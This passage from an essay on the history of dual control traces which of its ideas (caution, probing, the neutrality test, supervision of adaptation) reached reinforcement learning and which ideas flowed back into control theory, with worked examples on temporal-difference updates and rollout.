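| Turn-off | Aoki, 1967 | Safe sets that stop growing | Klenske and Hennig | Credited by specialists; a similar failure described separately |
| Neutrality test | Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974 | Active inference in which every action has the same epistemic value | Unclear | Reappeared in a special case |
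| Separate accounting for caution and probing | Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976 | Penalty plus bonus, as in SOOPER | Klenske and Hennig | Credited by specialists; similar structure elsewhere with different weights |
| Probing only what matters, when it is cheap | Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier, 1973 | Exploration aimed at the task | Klenske and Hennig | Credited, but only partly used |
| Supervision of adaptation | Extra rules around self-tuning regulators, 1980s | Fallback policies | Wendl and colleagues cite safety filters | Came through another branch of control |

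Half of the credits in the table depend on one paper, in which Klenske and Hennig explained turn-off, caution and probing in a machine-learning journal and cited the control engineers who had described them. All three ideas therefore appear in the learning literature, but one paper is not enough to show that many readers there adopted them.

The neutrality test may matter most to a designer, because it shows when exploration has no benefit. Bar-Shalom and Tse asked whether the controller's actions could change the information available to it. Recent regret analyses include a similar test, in which Vignola and colleagues ask whether the missing information would change the controller's decisions. A probe is worthwhile only if both are true.

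Supervision has moved from hand-written rules to calculated ones. Dumont's rule for the refiner reacted after a collapse, while SOOPER's rule uses a forecast to intervene before harm occurs. That forecast depends on a model with correct error bounds.

### Why so little carried over

Sutton and Barto suspect that optimal control and learning were slow to connect mainly because the disciplines were separate and had different goals. They add two technical obstacles. Researchers saw dynamic programming as a calculation to finish beforehand with an accurate model, and it works backwards from the last step, while a learner can only move forwards. Feldbaum had removed both obstacles in principle by computing in advance what to do for every belief the controller might hold. But few learning researchers would have seen his solution in a Soviet control journal, or Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1976 article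 in the *Annals of Economic and Social Measurement*.

Unclear writing and terminology may also have limited dual control's influence on reinforcement learning. Klenske and Hennig found two of the main 1973 papers difficult for modern readers to parse. They also note that "dual control" has come to mean both optimal exploration and any method that approximates it. A researcher who looked up the term might therefore find a method that adds a test signal and conclude that reinforcement learning already had one as good.

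Separate literatures cannot fully explain why reinforcement learning left out some of dual control's ideas, since Dayan and Sejnowski had put dual control in a title by 1996 and Sutton and Barto knew the term. Computation was also an obstacle, and Duff and Barto describe the computation for optimal learning as prohibitive. That is a good reason to abandon the exact solution, as control engineers also did, but it does not justify ignoring the simpler lessons. For example, a designer needs very little computing power to check whether a parameter affects the task before rewarding a robot for learning it.

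Control engineering's own record also weakens the idea that reinforcement learning was unusually inattentive to dual control. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, finds it sobering that so few adaptive control systems are in operation outside telecommunications after decades of effort. In telecommunications, he writes, systems sacrifice significant throughput to obtain informative data. A mobile phone network, for example, regularly transmits signals known to the receiver, which carry no message but let the receiver measure how the channel distorts other signals. This is a form of probing, and it suits telecommunications because it uses some capacity but damages nothing.

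Much of reinforcement learning also dealt with tasks that restart repeatedly with the same dynamics, where Klenske and Hennig accept that exploration bonuses and Thompson sampling can work well. If a badly timed experiment doubles the control cost of one run and the task repeats 100 times, the total rises by only 1 per cent. If there is only one run, the total doubles, so timing matters far more.

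Games gave researchers even less reason to care about model uncertainty. Gerald Tesauro's program learned backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, by playing against itself. The program had the exact rules, so there was no unknown gain to identify, and losing a game did no damage. The hard part was estimating the value of positions it had never seen, and dual control offered no help with that.

Most dual controllers also lacked hard safety limits, so researchers who wanted a safety guarantee during learning had to look to robust control, Lyapunov theory and confidence bounds. It was therefore reasonable for them not to cite Feldbaum for the guarantee. Dual control had more to offer them in choosing which of the permitted experiments to run.

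Almost nobody uses the exact solution because it is intractable, and safe exploration has its own kind of certificate because the problems differ. Neither reason explains why Mathis missed Bar-Shalom and Tse's work, since he was working on the same problem, with few enough unknown parameters for their method and no need for hard limits. The best explanation is that the literatures were separate, which probably also explains why the diagnostic ideas in the middle of the table reached so few people.

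### What control theory took back

Ideas have also moved from machine learning to dual control. Klenske and Hennig recast the 1970s algorithm as a tractable approximation to exact Bayesian inference, which let them replace its linear model with modern machine learning tools. They gave small examples with approximate Gaussian processes and with a neural network, whose weights replace the unknown physical parameters.

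Machine-learning theorists also gave adaptive control its finite-time regret bounds, which rest on inequalities that bound the likely error of estimates from finite data. Control engineers now use similar bounds to decide how long an experiment must last.

Banker and colleagues describe a closer combination, in which reinforcement learning adjusts a model predictive controller. The controller has a model, a cost function, limits and an estimate of the cost beyond its planning horizon. Together these parts assign a value to each state and action, and any of these parts can have adjustable parameters. After each real step, the learner compares the value it predicted with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose it predicted 10, received 1 and now values the next state at 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the learner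 adjusts the parameters to lower its prediction.

The controller keeps planning within its limits while it learns, and an engineer can read those limits, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The limits may still be wrong, as Banker and colleagues acknowledge. The learner also needs data from many states to make its values accurate everywhere, but a good controller keeps the system in a small desirable region. Deciding when it is worth leaving that region is still a dual control problem.

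Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* applies *rollout* to adaptive control. For each possible next action, rollout simulates the remaining steps under a simple policy, then picks the action with the best result. Bertsekas treats the unknown parameters as a hidden part of the state, to be estimated during control. If the simulated policy also updates its estimates, an action that reveals more about the parameters can lead to better simulated decisions later, and rollout will choose it when that gain exceeds any immediate loss.

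For the integrator with two steps left and a mean gain of zero, rollout with the cautious law gives the exact first input, of size 0.14, because the cautious law is optimal at the last step. With more steps left, the answer is only approximate, but the controller still probes, even though the cautious law it simulates is not designed to.

Bitmead is wary of taking too much from machine learning. An engineer collects data under one controller, or none, and uses them to design another, which will change the system's behaviour. Even a large amount of data from quiet operation may be of little help in predicting the new behaviour. He argues that designing from lightly checked data makes sense only in some circumstances, depending on the engineer's confidence in what is known about the system, the details of the data and the "appetite for failure". He also notes that informative data are often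 rare and expensive to produce, because experiments take time and resources that an engineer has to weigh against the benefit.
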